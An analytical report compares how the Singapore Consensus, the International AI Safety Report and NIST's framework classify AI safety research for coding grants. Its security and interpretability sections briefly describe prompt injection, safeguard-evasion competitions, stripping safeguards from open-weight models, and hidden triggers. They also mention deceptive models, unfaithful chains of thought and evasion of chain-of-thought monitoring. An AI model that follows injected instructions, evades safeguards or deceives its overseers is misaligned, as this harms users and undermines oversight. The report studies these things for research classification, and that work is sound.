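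The 2026 section on practices divides risk management into four components: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. Bengio and colleagues give examples of each. Threat modelling, which maps how a harm could come about, is a way to identify risks. Audits help to evaluate them, restrictions on who may use a model help to mitigate them, and whistleblower protection is part of governance.

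NIST's framework has a similar structure. Its second part sets out four functions for organisations that manage AI risk:

- Govern means setting policies, assigning responsibility and building a culture in which people take risk seriously.
- Map means establishing the context in which a system will operate and identifying the risks there.
- Measure means assessing those risks and tracking them over time.
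- Manage means deciding which risks to act on and committing resources to them.

The NIST framework's Map function corresponds closely to identification in the International AI Safety Report, Measure to analysis and evaluation, and Manage to mitigation. In both documents, governance supports the other three.

The NIST functions describe what organisations do, so they are awkward for coding research grants. A hospital that records a diagnostic tool's errors and a university team that develops a better way to detect them both serve the Measure function, but only the university team is doing research. The functions are also too broad to separate safety research from other research, because almost any study that evaluates an AI system involves measurement. An analyst can use them to describe awards that have already qualified under one of the seven trustworthiness characteristics, but not to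 decide which awards qualify.

The characteristics do not limit the kind of work either. NIST writes that accountability and transparency concern an organisation's internal processes as well as the system, and that safe operation depends partly on responsible decisions by the people who deploy and use the system. It also recommends using evidence from past incidents to document risks. Organisational studies and incident research therefore fit NIST's list at least as well as they fit the Singapore agenda, and policy research can too if it serves one of the characteristics.

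The report's lists of practices need a similar rule. Writing an acceptable use policy is ordinary company business, but a project that tests whether such policies reduce misuse is research on that practice. Such research is clearly needed, since Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well current practices work. The section on technical safeguards is easier to use because it covers methods that are themselves active subjects of research, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data and removing harmful knowledge from a trained model.

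The 2026 Singapore Consensus twice raises the same problem of separating research from other work. Its companion report on managing the risks of AI agents sets out ten principles drawn largely from industry practice, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. A company that follows this principle is not doing safety research, though a team working on one of the report's open problems may be. The Consensus's goals for societal resilience also include better public understanding of AI. A grant that only teaches people how to recognise AI scams is education, but one that studies which kind of teaching protects them is research.

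### Both tests by document and edition

| Document and edition | Systems covered | Kinds of work covered | Limits on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus 2025, Song and colleagues | Primarily general-purpose AI, including agents and robotic actions | Technical safety research on risk assessment, development and control | Excludes policy research and work that only makes AI more powerful |
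| Singapore Consensus 2026, Bengio and colleagues | Primarily general-purpose AI | Technical safety research on risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience | As in 2025, and also excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars |
| International AI Safety Report 2025, Bengio | General-purpose AI, with a focus on the most advanced | Evidence on capabilities, risks and technical approaches to managing them | Excludes narrow AI as a subject, but uses evidence about it |
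| International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues | General-purpose AI, with a focus on the frontier | Evidence on capabilities, emerging risks and technical, organisational and societal ways to manage them | Leaves broader concerns such as bias and copyright to other assessments |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, NIST | AI systems of every kind | Any work that serves one of the seven characteristics | No exclusion by type of system or by discipline |

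## Where reliability, robustness, security and explainability fall

An award within a document's scope still has to match something the document covers. All three documents recognise reliability, robustness, security and explainability in some form, so these should be the easiest components to match. But the documents attach different conditions to the same component, and for explainability they use the same words to mean nearly opposite things.

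### Accuracy and reliability

The NIST characteristic "valid and reliable" is the broadest entry. NIST calls a system reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Accuracy is how close a system's results come to the true values. Accuracy and robustness both contribute to validity, although NIST warns that the two can conflict.

NIST's conditions on accuracy concern how people measure it. The test data should be realistic and representative of expected use, the documentation should describe the test method, and the results should hold outside the training conditions. An analyst who adopts the technical reading can use these conditions to filter out ordinary engineering, but has to defend the filter because NIST does not propose it. A plan to test a diagnostic model on scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data would qualify,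 while a plan to beat the best published score on a standard benchmark would not.

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report treat unreliability as a risk. In 2025 Bengio put "Reliability issues" first among the malfunctions, ahead of bias and loss of control. The 2026 edition has a section called "Reliability challenges", in which Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. They describe five kinds of failure:

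- Hallucination is presenting false information as fact, such as a court precedent that does not exist.
- Basic reasoning failures include getting a calculation wrong.
- Out-of-distribution failures happen on unfamiliar inputs, as when a change of lighting makes a model misclassify an image.
- Tool-use failures affect AI agents. One agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.
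- Multi-agent failures arise between systems, for example when several agents mismanage a shared resource because each follows its own incentives.

These failures are in the report because of the harm they can do. Bengio and colleagues cite misdiagnoses, errors in legal briefs and financial losses, as well as a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. One remedy they describe for hallucination is fine-tuning a model to reason better, which a company would also do to make its product more capable. A coder who matched awards to the remedies would therefore count a lot of ordinary capability research. It is safer to match awards to the failures, and to require the abstract to connect the failure to some harm.

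Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus has a general entry for accuracy or reliability, although "reliable" appears in a chapter title. Both editions cover specific kinds of unreliability, such as making false statements or failing under attack. The 2026 edition also covers how to measure reliability. Bengio and colleagues report consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what agents reliably do on real tasks, and they want benchmarks that close these gaps.

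Suppose a team tries to make a general-purpose model transcribe meetings more accurately and tests it on recordings of real meetings. The project passes the technical reading of NIST's list because it improves accuracy, but it fails under the Singapore Consensus because its only result is a more capable model. A project to stop a customer-service agent from sending users' private photographs to outside companies passes under the 2026 International AI Safety Report because it remedies a tool-use failure. It fails the safe-only reading because such a leak does not normally endanger anyone's life, health or property.

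### Robustness

NIST takes its definition of robustness, which it also calls "generalizability", from an international standard: a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A program that reads chest scans is robust in this sense if it works equally well on images from a new brand of scanner. NIST covers deliberate attacks separately, under "secure and resilient". When an abstract contains the word "robust", a coder using NIST's list has to find out whether the difficult inputs arise by accident or whether someone designs them to make the system fail.

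Each edition of the Singapore Consensus defines a robust system as one that continues to behave as intended in a broad range of circumstances, including when it receives unfamiliar inputs or inputs designed to make it fail. The glossary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report instead defines robustness as behaving *safely* in a wide range of circumstances, which includes withstanding malicious users.

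Whether robustness is defined by performance, intended behaviour or safety can change how a project is classified. A project to keep a chatbot's translations equally good across regional dialects counts as robustness research under NIST's definition but not under the report's, since a clumsy translation is seldom unsafe. However, Bengio and colleagues note that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. A project to make a chatbot keep refusing dangerous requests in those languages would count under the report's definition.

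The Singapore headings on robustness became narrower between editions. In 2025 Song and colleagues had sections called "Robustness", on training, and "Robustness testing". In 2026 the corresponding headings are "Adversarial Robustness" and "Red-teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Accidental failures are still covered, although the new headings might suggest otherwise. Bengio and colleagues kept the broad definition of robustness, and their section on red-teaming still includes testing in novel contexts, including unprecedented events. An award for testing whether a general-purpose model stays trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions therefore qualifies under both editions.

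Adversarial training shows why coders should not classify grants by technique either. Developers construct inputs that make a model misbehave, train the model to respond to them properly, and repeat the process when someone finds new ones. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe it both as a way to reduce unintended failures and as a defence against malicious users. In NIST's terms, it belongs to "valid and reliable" when used for the first purpose and to "secure and resilient" when used for the second. The technical reading counts grants for either purpose, so the distinction affects only the breakdown by characteristic.

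### Truthfulness

Only the Singapore Consensus has a heading for truthfulness. Both of its editions distinguish incompetence, where a system fails to work out what is true, from dishonesty, where it asserts something it internally represents as false. Telling them apart requires some access to the model's internal states. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that researchers could sometimes determine what a model assesses to be true, and that without this insight, honesty had no working definition. The 2026 edition says more cautiously that interpretability techniques can in some cases "suggest" what a model assesses to be true.

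Bengio and colleagues consider untrue statements by AI systems harmful whatever their cause, partly because they could damage education and public knowledge. An abstract about reducing false statements by a general-purpose model therefore doesn't have to name a particular victim or accident to be counted. Bengio and colleagues also report that frontier models now hallucinate less often, while researchers have documented distinct incidents of strategic dishonesty.

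The 2026 International AI Safety Report treats hallucination as a reliability risk, but lists deception, meaning behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, among the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. NIST defines accuracy by comparing a result with the truth, regardless of what the system represented internally, so a false statement is equally inaccurate whether it is a mistake or a lie.

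A project to teach a language model to admit when it is unsure of a historical date qualifies under the Singapore Consensus. It would also qualify under NIST's technical reading as work on accuracy, but not under the safe-only reading, because a wrong date rarely endangers anyone.

### Verification

In the Singapore Consensus, verification means giving evidence or a guarantee that a system meets its specification. Validation means making sure that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A system that does exactly what a badly chosen specification requires could pass verification but fail validation.

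In its chapter on the characteristics, NIST defines validation but not verification. It defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. A proof that a system meets such a requirement is objective evidence, so most verification projects fit "valid and reliable". Projects that aim to prove that a system can't injure anyone also fit "safe".

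In 2025 Song and colleagues had two entries for this work. "Guaranteed safety by design" covered ways to build a system so that it must meet its specification, such as translating what a model has learned into program code that researchers can check. "Quantitative and formal verification" covered ways to check a system, though they noted that a formal proof gives complete certainty only if its assumptions hold. The 2026 edition combines the two under "Quantitative verification of safety properties", so a coder should check that the property relates to safety. Proving that an AI-written program cannot escape its container would qualify, but proving that it sorts a list in the fewest possible steps would not.

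The 2026 International AI Safety Report includes proofs among its technical safeguards. Bengio and colleagues caution that the proofs assume a model will be used under the conditions in which it was tested, that researchers have not tried them against many types of adversary, and that the methods do not yet scale to large models. Experts disagree considerably about how promising the proofs are. That disagreement is about how well the research will work, so it gives a coder no reason to exclude an award.

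NIST's safe-only reading is usually the stricter test, but it can include projects that the 2026 Singapore Consensus excludes. For example, a project to prove that the neural network in an insulin pump never delivers more than a set dose easily qualifies under the NIST reading. It fails under the Consensus because the network is a narrow system.

### Security

NIST lists three common security concerns under "secure and resilient". Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model fail. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker may also use a system's public interface to extract the model, its training data or other intellectual property. A secure system preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use, and a resilient one withstands unexpected events or at least fails gracefully.

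The safe-only reading excludes security research, even though an attack on a medical system could kill someone. NIST's definition of "safe" covers only defined conditions, and attackers look for conditions the designers did not foresee. A coder can make an exception when an abstract states an aim of preventing injury. For example, a defence against altered road signs that could send a car into oncoming traffic serves both safety and security.

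The Singapore Consensus counts work on attacks as safety research if the attacks make AI systems behave harmfully. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. They describe adversarial training as a "standard but flawed" defence, but report that developers' efforts have greatly increased the work needed to get past safeguards. Research on better attacks can count even if the team never repairs the models it breaks, because both editions call for more effective ways to test systems.

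**Tampering with released models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, for example to remove its safeguards. In 2025 Song and colleagues classed resistance to such tampering as a kind of robustness and reported that a few dozen steps of training on harmful data could often undo existing protections. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues covered the topic in a separate section on open-weight models. They reported that the best "unlearning" methods, which try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, could withstand several hundred steps. They also cite an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than methods applied after the initial training did.

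Work on tamper resistance is harder to place in NIST's framework. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has permission to use it, so retraining it is not unauthorised access. But NIST's concept of resilience also covers abuse and misuse of a model, so tamper resistance still fits under "secure and resilient".

The 2026 International AI Safety Report also has a section on open-weight models, which describes how easily users can remove their safeguards. Its glossary is misleading here, though, because Bengio and colleagues use "tampering" to mean secretly interfering with a system's development, such as by inserting hidden code, which is closer to data poisoning. Neither Singapore edition has a heading for poisoning, but Song and colleagues describe model organisms with hidden triggers like those a malicious developer could insert. An award for detecting such triggers fits their edition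 well.

**Copying and theft.** In distillation, one model learns from the outputs of another. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper models, but an outsider can use it to copy a commercial model without permission. Song and colleagues listed resistance to harmful distillation as a research problem because a copy can reproduce the original's capabilities and help people prepare attacks on the original. A project to make a chatbot's answers useless for training a copy therefore fits the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus and NIST's technical reading, but it matches no heading in the 2026 edition. A project that aims only to protect a company's income still meets NIST's criterion, which includes intellectual property, but fits neither edition of the Singapore Consensus well.

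**Attacks on agents.** In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's. NIST's 2023 chapter does not name this attack, but it comes under resilience because it is an adversarial use of the system. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists defences against prompt injection as a priority for agents. The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers it in a box within the section on reliability, separate from unintended failures. The report shows that developer-reported success rates for these attacks fell for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but describes the rates as still relatively high.

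**AI for cybersecurity.** NIST's characteristic concerns the security of the AI system itself, not the use of AI to protect something else. A project to build an agent that finds and patches flaws in a hospital's billing software would pass under the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which includes AI tools for cyber defence. It would fail all three readings of NIST's list unless the researchers also made the agent itself more trustworthy. A coder who searched for the word "security" would probably miss this difference.

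### NIST's finer categories of attack

"Secure and resilient" is a very broad code, but an analyst can subdivide it with a separate NIST taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out common terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them. HSToday's trade-press summary, *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*, describes two broad classes of target, predictive AI and generative AI. The attacks can come at any stage from training to deployment.

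On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, which focuses on AI agents and adds an index of the attacks on them. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a spammer might add mislabelled emails to a spam filter's training data to get messages through. This attack targets a predictive system during training and requires control over some of the data, but the spammer may know nothing about how the filter works. A prompt injection against a shopping agent differs in nearly all these respects. It targets a generative system after deployment, and the attacker needs to control only a page that the agent visits.

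These categories help coders describe security awards consistently, but they do not determine which awards are safety research. A taxonomy of this kind covers both copying a model to avoid paying for it and manipulating a model into giving instructions for a weapon. The attacker's goal is the most useful category for separating the two, because it indicates what harm a successful attack would do. An analyst could count defences against attacks that would cause physical harm and record defences of commercial secrets separately.

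The 2026 text is still a draft, open for comment until 18 December, so its categories may change. It also uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the 2025 edition used "AI". An analyst who needs stable codes now should use the 2025 edition and say so.

### Explainability and interpretability

NIST says transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made the decision and what the result means to the user. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in light of its purpose. If a bank's model refuses a loan, describing the calculations behind the refusal falls under explainability, while telling the applicant that their existing debts were too large falls under interpretability.

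In the 2025 Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues use "interpretability" as the general term for techniques that give insight into why a system behaves as it does. "Explainability" is the subset of these techniques that attribute a model's behaviour to features of its input, such as the words in a question that most affected the answer. They list it beside mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model works and represents concepts internally.

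The two vocabularies are therefore almost reversed. Mechanistic interpretability is about mechanisms, so it fits NIST's "explainability" despite its name. Identifying debt as the feature that led to a refusal is "explainability" for Song and colleagues, but it is closer to NIST's "interpretability". The 2026 International AI Safety Report does not make this distinction. It defines interpretability as how well people can understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output, and its glossary has no entry for explainability.

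| Work | Name in NIST's framework | Name in the 2025 Singapore text | Name in the 2026 International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the internal mechanism that produces a behaviour | Explainability | Mechanistic interpretability | Interpretability |
| Showing which features of an input led to a result | Mostly interpretability | Explainability | Interpretability |

This clash affects keyword searches and any breakdown of a total based on NIST's list, but not the total itself, because NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic. Both kinds of work count under the all-seven reading, and neither counts under the other two. A coder who puts abstracts containing "interpretability" in one category and those containing "explainability" in another is sorting by the applicants' vocabulary. It is better to record what the project explains and who will use the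 explanation.

The intended user matters because the documents differ on what explanations are for. NIST assumes that people perceive risk partly because they can't make sense of a system's output, and it recommends fitting descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill. It also values explanations for debugging and monitoring. Song and colleagues want explanations to provide evidence of whether a system is trustworthy, and to help diagnose errors and work out who is accountable for a failure.

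A project to make a chatbot's explanations of its medical advice easier for patients to follow passes the all-seven reading. It fails under the Singapore Consensus if the researchers never check whether the explanations are true, since a clear explanation can misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues warn that people who oversee AI systems often trust them more than they should, and a fluent but false explanation might make this worse.

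### Methods for understanding models

The 2025 Singapore Consensus put five kinds of research under interpretability: mechanistic interpretability, explainability, the faithfulness of chains of thought, the attribution of behaviour to training data, and the study of goals in AI systems. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues renamed the section "Understanding system behavior and cognition", and explainability no longer has an entry. The section keeps mechanistic interpretability and adds a "cognitive science" of AI models, which studies models through behavioural experiments like those in psychology.

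A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. It is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached the answer. Both editions include an example in which a model gives a logical argument for an answer it actually chose because the correct option in the test was always "B". Research on faithfulness is now in the chapter on control, with other ways of monitoring a system in use. This research fits "explainable and interpretable" in NIST's list, so it fails the technical reading, however important it may be for catching a deceptive model.

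The 2026 Singapore Consensus moves training-data attribution to the section on training data, because the results could help developers choose safer data. NIST mentions it under "accountable and transparent", as a way to support both. A project to find the documents from which a model learned to deceive its users would therefore qualify under both Singapore editions but not under NIST's technical reading. An analyst using the all-seven reading would count it, though not as explainability.

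The missing entry for explainability is harder to interpret. Contributors may have decided that other work was more urgent, since Song and colleagues had already called the available tools "often unreliable", or the entry may have disappeared because the section was reorganised. The list of key updates at the front of the 2026 edition does not mention the change. The stated scope does not exclude explainability, so its absence from the agenda is weak evidence against counting it. Bengio and colleagues also still describe interpretability in general as a way to understand why a system behaves as it does. A reasonable rule for the 2026 edition is to count input attribution when researchers use it to find or correct a harmful behaviour in a general-purpose model, and to mark other explainability projects as uncertain.

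Confidence in mechanistic interpretability also fell between the two editions. In 2025 Song and colleagues considered it uniquely able to assess what happens inside a model. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues found it unclear how much new techniques improve on simpler methods, some of which don't look inside the model. Some leading developers nevertheless use interpretability to supplement their safety tests and to monitor models in operation. The main research goal is now to find out whether it offers a practical advantage, so a project that compares it with simpler methods fits the 2026 agenda particularly well, even if it finds no advantage.

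The International AI Safety Report has covered research into the inner workings of AI models from the start. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) included it, along with adversarial training, under "Training more trustworthy models". It said researchers were only beginning to analyse the inner workings of general-purpose models, and suggested that progress could help developers understand and edit them more reliably. Bengio kept the section title in the first full edition in 2025.

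In the 2026 edition's fuller assessment, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that interpretability techniques depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. In a proof of concept, however, tools for analysing a language model's internal computation helped evaluators identify harmful behaviours. The report groups interpretability with verification as a technical safeguard, but notes that both have seen little use in production systems. It lists chain-of-thought monitoring as a separate safeguard, which is effective for spotting flawed reasoning but can fail if developers train a model to write harmless-looking chains of thought.

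These passages support counting interpretability research that aims to find risks or show that a model is safe. They give less support for counting explanations meant only to make a product more convenient. The same condition applies to the report's other entries in the table below, which lists the closest match for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | NIST framework 1.0 | Singapore Consensus 2025 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
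|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Valid and reliable | No general entry | No general entry | Reliability challenges, if errors cause harm |
| Reliability | Valid and reliable | No general entry | System evaluations, for measuring it | Reliability challenges |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | Valid and reliable | Robustness testing | Red-teaming | Reliability challenges |
| Truthfulness | Valid and reliable, as accuracy | Truthfulness and honesty | Truthfulness and honesty | Reliability challenges for hallucination, loss of control for deception |
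| Verification | Valid and reliable, sometimes safe | Guaranteed safety by design; quantitative and formal verification | Quantitative verification of safety properties | Technical safeguards |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | Secure and resilient | Robustness; robustness testing | Adversarial robustness; red-teaming | Technical safeguards |
| Resistance to data poisoning | Secure and resilient | Model organisms, for hidden triggers | No separate heading | Reliability challenges, as a deliberate cause of failure |
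| Resistance to copying by distillation | Secure and resilient | Robustness | No separate heading | No listed safeguard |
| Tamper resistance of released models | Secure and resilient | Robustness | Safer open-weight models | Open-weight models |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability | Understanding system behaviour and cognition | Technical safeguards |
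| Attribution to input features | Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability, as "explainability" | No separate entry | Interpretability, as the glossary defines it |
| Faithfulness of chains of thought | Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability | Control, monitoring and intervention | Technical safeguards |
| Attribution to training data | Accountable and transparent | Interpretability | Training data and pretraining methods | No listed safeguard |

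## Where privacy, fairness and accountability fall

All three documents include some work on reliability and security, but they differ on privacy, fairness and accountability. The NIST framework lists each of these under its own characteristic of trustworthy AI, separate from "safe". The Singapore Consensus has no heading for privacy or fairness, and covers accountability mainly through practical tools such as audits and logs. The International AI Safety Report had sections on bias and privacy in 2025, but the 2026 edition has neither. Whether a fairness grant counts can therefore depend on which document, and even which edition, is used.

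### Privacy

NIST describes privacy as the norms and practices that help to safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity. These cover freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's control over what others learn about them. AI adds a difficulty because a model can infer private facts that nobody disclosed, such as a customer's pregnancy from her purchases.

Designers can reduce these risks with privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). One example is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model hardly depends on any one person's record. Designers can also remove names and other identifying details, or release only totals for large groups. NIST warns that these techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can also affect fairness. Small minorities are likely to suffer most, because noise that barely changes the results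 for a million patients can hide a real pattern among fifty.

Work on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) passes the all-seven reading but usually fails the other two. The main exception is work that overlaps with security, since "secure and resilient" covers the theft of training data. For example, a defence against attackers who question a hospital's chatbot until it repeats a patient's notes passes the technical reading. A project on asking patients for consent in clearer language does not, although both abstracts would probably contain the word "privacy".

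The 2025 Singapore Consensus mentions privacy mostly in passing. It lists privacy among the real-world impacts that field tests should measure, along with deepfakes and market concentration. It also describes privacy as a difficulty in tracking how people use AI, because companies can learn about emerging risks from usage data but have to protect their users. A method for collecting usage statistics without exposing individual conversations would therefore match the agenda, but a method for training a model on medical records without exposing the patients matches no heading, although the underlying mathematics might be the same.

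Some of the confidentiality research in the Singapore Consensus protects companies more than individuals. Song and colleagues want "double-blind" evaluations, in which outside evaluators can't read a model's parameters and the developer can't see which tests they run. The 2026 edition adds confidential computing, which stops a data centre's owner from learning what a customer is running unless the customer chooses to share proof of it. These projects match the agenda because they make outside scrutiny or the verification of agreements easier. They fit less well under NIST's privacy characteristic, which concerns people's identity and dignity.

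The 2025 International AI Safety Report is the only one of the safety documents with a full treatment of privacy. Bengio defined it as the right of a person or group to control how others access or process their sensitive information and activities, and divided the risks by how they arise:

- Training risks come from the data a model learns from. Models can memorise some of it, and researchers have reconstructed entire training examples.
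- Use risks come from information that people give a system while using it, such as the medical records that a clinical assistant consults before answering.
- Intentional harm risks come from people who use AI to violate someone's privacy, for instance by inferring facts about them from large amounts of data.

The International AI Safety Report says that researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations associated with general-purpose AI, but that the scale is hard to assess because many victims never learn of the harm. A grant for privacy-preserving training of a general-purpose model directly matches the report's section on technical methods for privacy.

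Two machine unlearning projects with nearly identical algorithms could receive different codes because their purposes differ. According to Bengio, researchers first proposed unlearning to protect privacy and copyright by removing the influence of particular training data. They now also use it to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A project that removes information about named individuals from a language model is privacy research under the 2025 report. The Singapore Consensus places unlearning under work on avoiding hazardous capabilities, so the project fits there only if its method also works on dangerous knowledge.

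### Fairness and bias

For NIST, fairness includes concerns for equality and equity, and work on it addresses harmful bias and discrimination. NIST offers no single test for fairness because standards differ between cultures and applications. Reducing bias does not by itself make a system fair. For example, a service could predict equally well for every ethnic group and still be unusable for blind people or those without internet access.

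NIST distinguishes three categories of bias, each of which can occur without prejudice or any intention to discriminate:

- Systemic bias is present in datasets, in the practices of organisations and in society at large. If a bank has long refused loans in certain districts, a model trained on its decisions will probably do the same.
- Computational and statistical bias often stems from unrepresentative samples, such as a collection of skin-cancer images that contains few photographs of dark skin.
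- Human-cognitive bias concerns how people use information from an AI system to make a decision or fill in what they don't know. A doctor might stop considering other illnesses once the computer has suggested one.

The skin-cancer example could also count under narrower readings of the NIST list. In its passage on accuracy, NIST notes that measurements may include separate results for different segments of the data. A project that measures a classifier's accuracy for each skin type therefore fits "valid and reliable" as well as fairness, and counts under the technical reading. There is also a good case for classifying it as "safe", because a missed cancer endangers the patient's health. A project that compares a hiring tool's error rates for men and women also counts under the technical reading, but there is no similar case for classifying it as "safe". An analyst who adopts the technical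 reading to keep fairness out of the total will still count a good deal of fairness work as accuracy work.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report classifies bias as a malfunction and gives it eight pages, about twice as many as reliability. Its definition covers systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews, which includes political slant as well as discrimination. One study found that a model gave more conservative answers in languages associated with more conservative societies. Others found that models respond differently to African American Vernacular English than to Standard American English, and that models used to screen CVs often prefer white women's names to Black women's names.

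Much fairness research fails the system test, so this comparison doesn't apply to it. Some of the best-known evidence concerns facial recognition, predictions of reoffending and healthcare tools that underestimate the needs of patients from marginalised racial groups. The 2025 report cites all of these as narrow systems that illustrate the problem, but a grant to repair one of them is outside its scope.

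Developers can try to reduce bias by balancing the data before training, changing the training process or adjusting the outputs afterwards. Bengio reported substantial improvements but no reliable solution. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers, for example, can introduce new biases that depend on who the raters are.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose a tool flags patients for follow-up, and a disease affects 50 of the 100 patients in group A but only 20 of the 100 in group B. In both groups the tool finds 80% of the sick patients, and 80% of the patients it flags are sick. In group A it flags 40 sick patients and 10 healthy ones, so 20% of the 50 healthy patients get a false alarm. In group B it flags 16 sick patients and 4 healthy ones, so only 5% of the 80 healthy patients do. The three rates are linked by

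$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot s,$$

where $p$ is the share of the group with the disease, $s$ is the share of sick patients the tool finds, and $v$ is the share of flagged patients who are sick. If $p$ differs between groups while $s$ and $v$ are equal, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless the tool finds nobody or never flags a healthy patient. Bengio reports results of this kind as an "impossibility theorem" about fairness. The same passage cites researchers who argue that a system can meet several criteria to a significant extent, and studies in which reducing bias cost little accuracy.

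Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most in a given use. The Singapore Consensus recognises the problem of deciding what a system should do when people disagree, and much of the work related to fairness fits there. Under "Balancing competing preferences", Song and colleagues call such disagreement fundamentally unsolvable but point to accepted ways of managing it, such as voting. They suggest drawing on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. A second heading, "Ethical and legal alignment", covers how to make a system's specification respect laws and ethical principles, and how autonomous systems can learn to follow the law. A project to make a general-purpose recruitment agent obey anti-discrimination law could reasonably be classified under this heading, although the entry does not mention discrimination.

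The 2026 Singapore edition combines these subjects as "Pluralistic and legal alignment". Pluralistic alignment means balancing different viewpoints in ways people can accept as legitimate. The entry warns against "pluralism washing", because technical work on pluralism fails to address deeper problems of systematic bias and social power, and can distract from them. Matching a grant to pluralistic alignment therefore does not also match it to fairness, since a system that lets users vote on its rules could still treat a minority badly.

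Both Singapore editions cover measuring unfairness better than correcting it. A study of whether general-purpose AI increases inequality qualifies as a field test, but a method for removing gender stereotypes from an image generator fits under no heading. The 2026 edition also calls for benchmarks that test safety in many languages. It lists them under evaluation, but they can measure fairness too, for example by showing that a chatbot protects English speakers better than Swahili speakers.

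### Accountability and transparency

According to NIST, accountability presupposes transparency, which is the extent to which information about an AI system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are dealing with AI. This information ranges from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system and when. People often need it to seek redress. For example, if an automated system wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person can hardly appeal without knowing how the decision was made. Transparency does not make a system accurate, secure or fair, but without it outsiders have difficulty checking whether the system is.

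Some transparency work also falls under NIST's "safe" characteristic. NIST lists clear information for deployers, and documentation of risks based on evidence from incidents, among the ways to make AI systems operate more safely. A project to design labels showing hospitals which patients a diagnostic tool is likely to misdiagnose could therefore qualify even if only the "safe" characteristic counts. A project to help people appeal against benefit decisions would qualify only if all seven NIST characteristics count.

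Bail decisions are harder to classify. NIST advises developers and deployers to consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices when consequences are severe, such as when "life and liberty are at stake". However, its definition of "safe" doesn't include liberty. If a tool that advises judges causes someone to be wrongly kept in prison, the harm is severe enough to call for greater accountability but isn't necessarily a safety failure in NIST's terms.

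The Singapore Consensus has no section called "accountability", but it contains many of the tools that accountability requires. In 2025 Song and colleagues listed these among others:

- Secure evaluation infrastructure lets outside auditors examine a model without exposing the developer's intellectual property.
- Logging infrastructure records what AI systems do, so that investigators can reconstruct a harmful event.
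- Data provenance identifies AI-generated content, for example by watermarking, and model provenance traces where a model came from.
- Agent authentication verifies the identity of an AI agent that uses a web service.

Song and colleagues expected logging to improve "awareness and accountability" as agents gain influence, and compared shared incident records to the accident data that competing aircraft manufacturers exchange. The 2026 edition reports growing agreement on identity credentials for agents, but also that some popular agents ignore the files that set out what automated visitors to a website may access. Its companion report includes traceable identity, auditability and legibility among its principles, and divides responsibility for managing agents among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

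NIST's characteristic centres on people who interact with a system or seek redress for its mistakes, while the Singapore tools mainly serve auditors, developers and authorities. A log that shows why an agent transferred money to a stranger fits both. A public register of the algorithms a city uses fits NIST's characteristic well but the Singapore agenda poorly, because most of the algorithms would be narrow systems and the register would not be technical research.

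Neither edition of the International AI Safety Report has a section on accountability, but both treat secrecy as an obstacle to safety. In 2025 Bengio reported that legal uncertainty over copyright had led companies to share less about their training data, which made third-party safety research harder. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues observed that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and listed incident reporting as a practice for managing risk. A grant to improve incident reports fits the chapter on risk management, even though the introductory note on scope lists "accountability" among the broader concerns the report leaves to others.

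### The narrower scope of the 2026 International AI Safety Report

The contents page of the International AI Safety Report no longer lists bias among the malfunctions, which leaves reliability and loss of control. It lists two systemic risks instead of the earlier six. Privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research are gone, labour remains, and risks to human autonomy are new.

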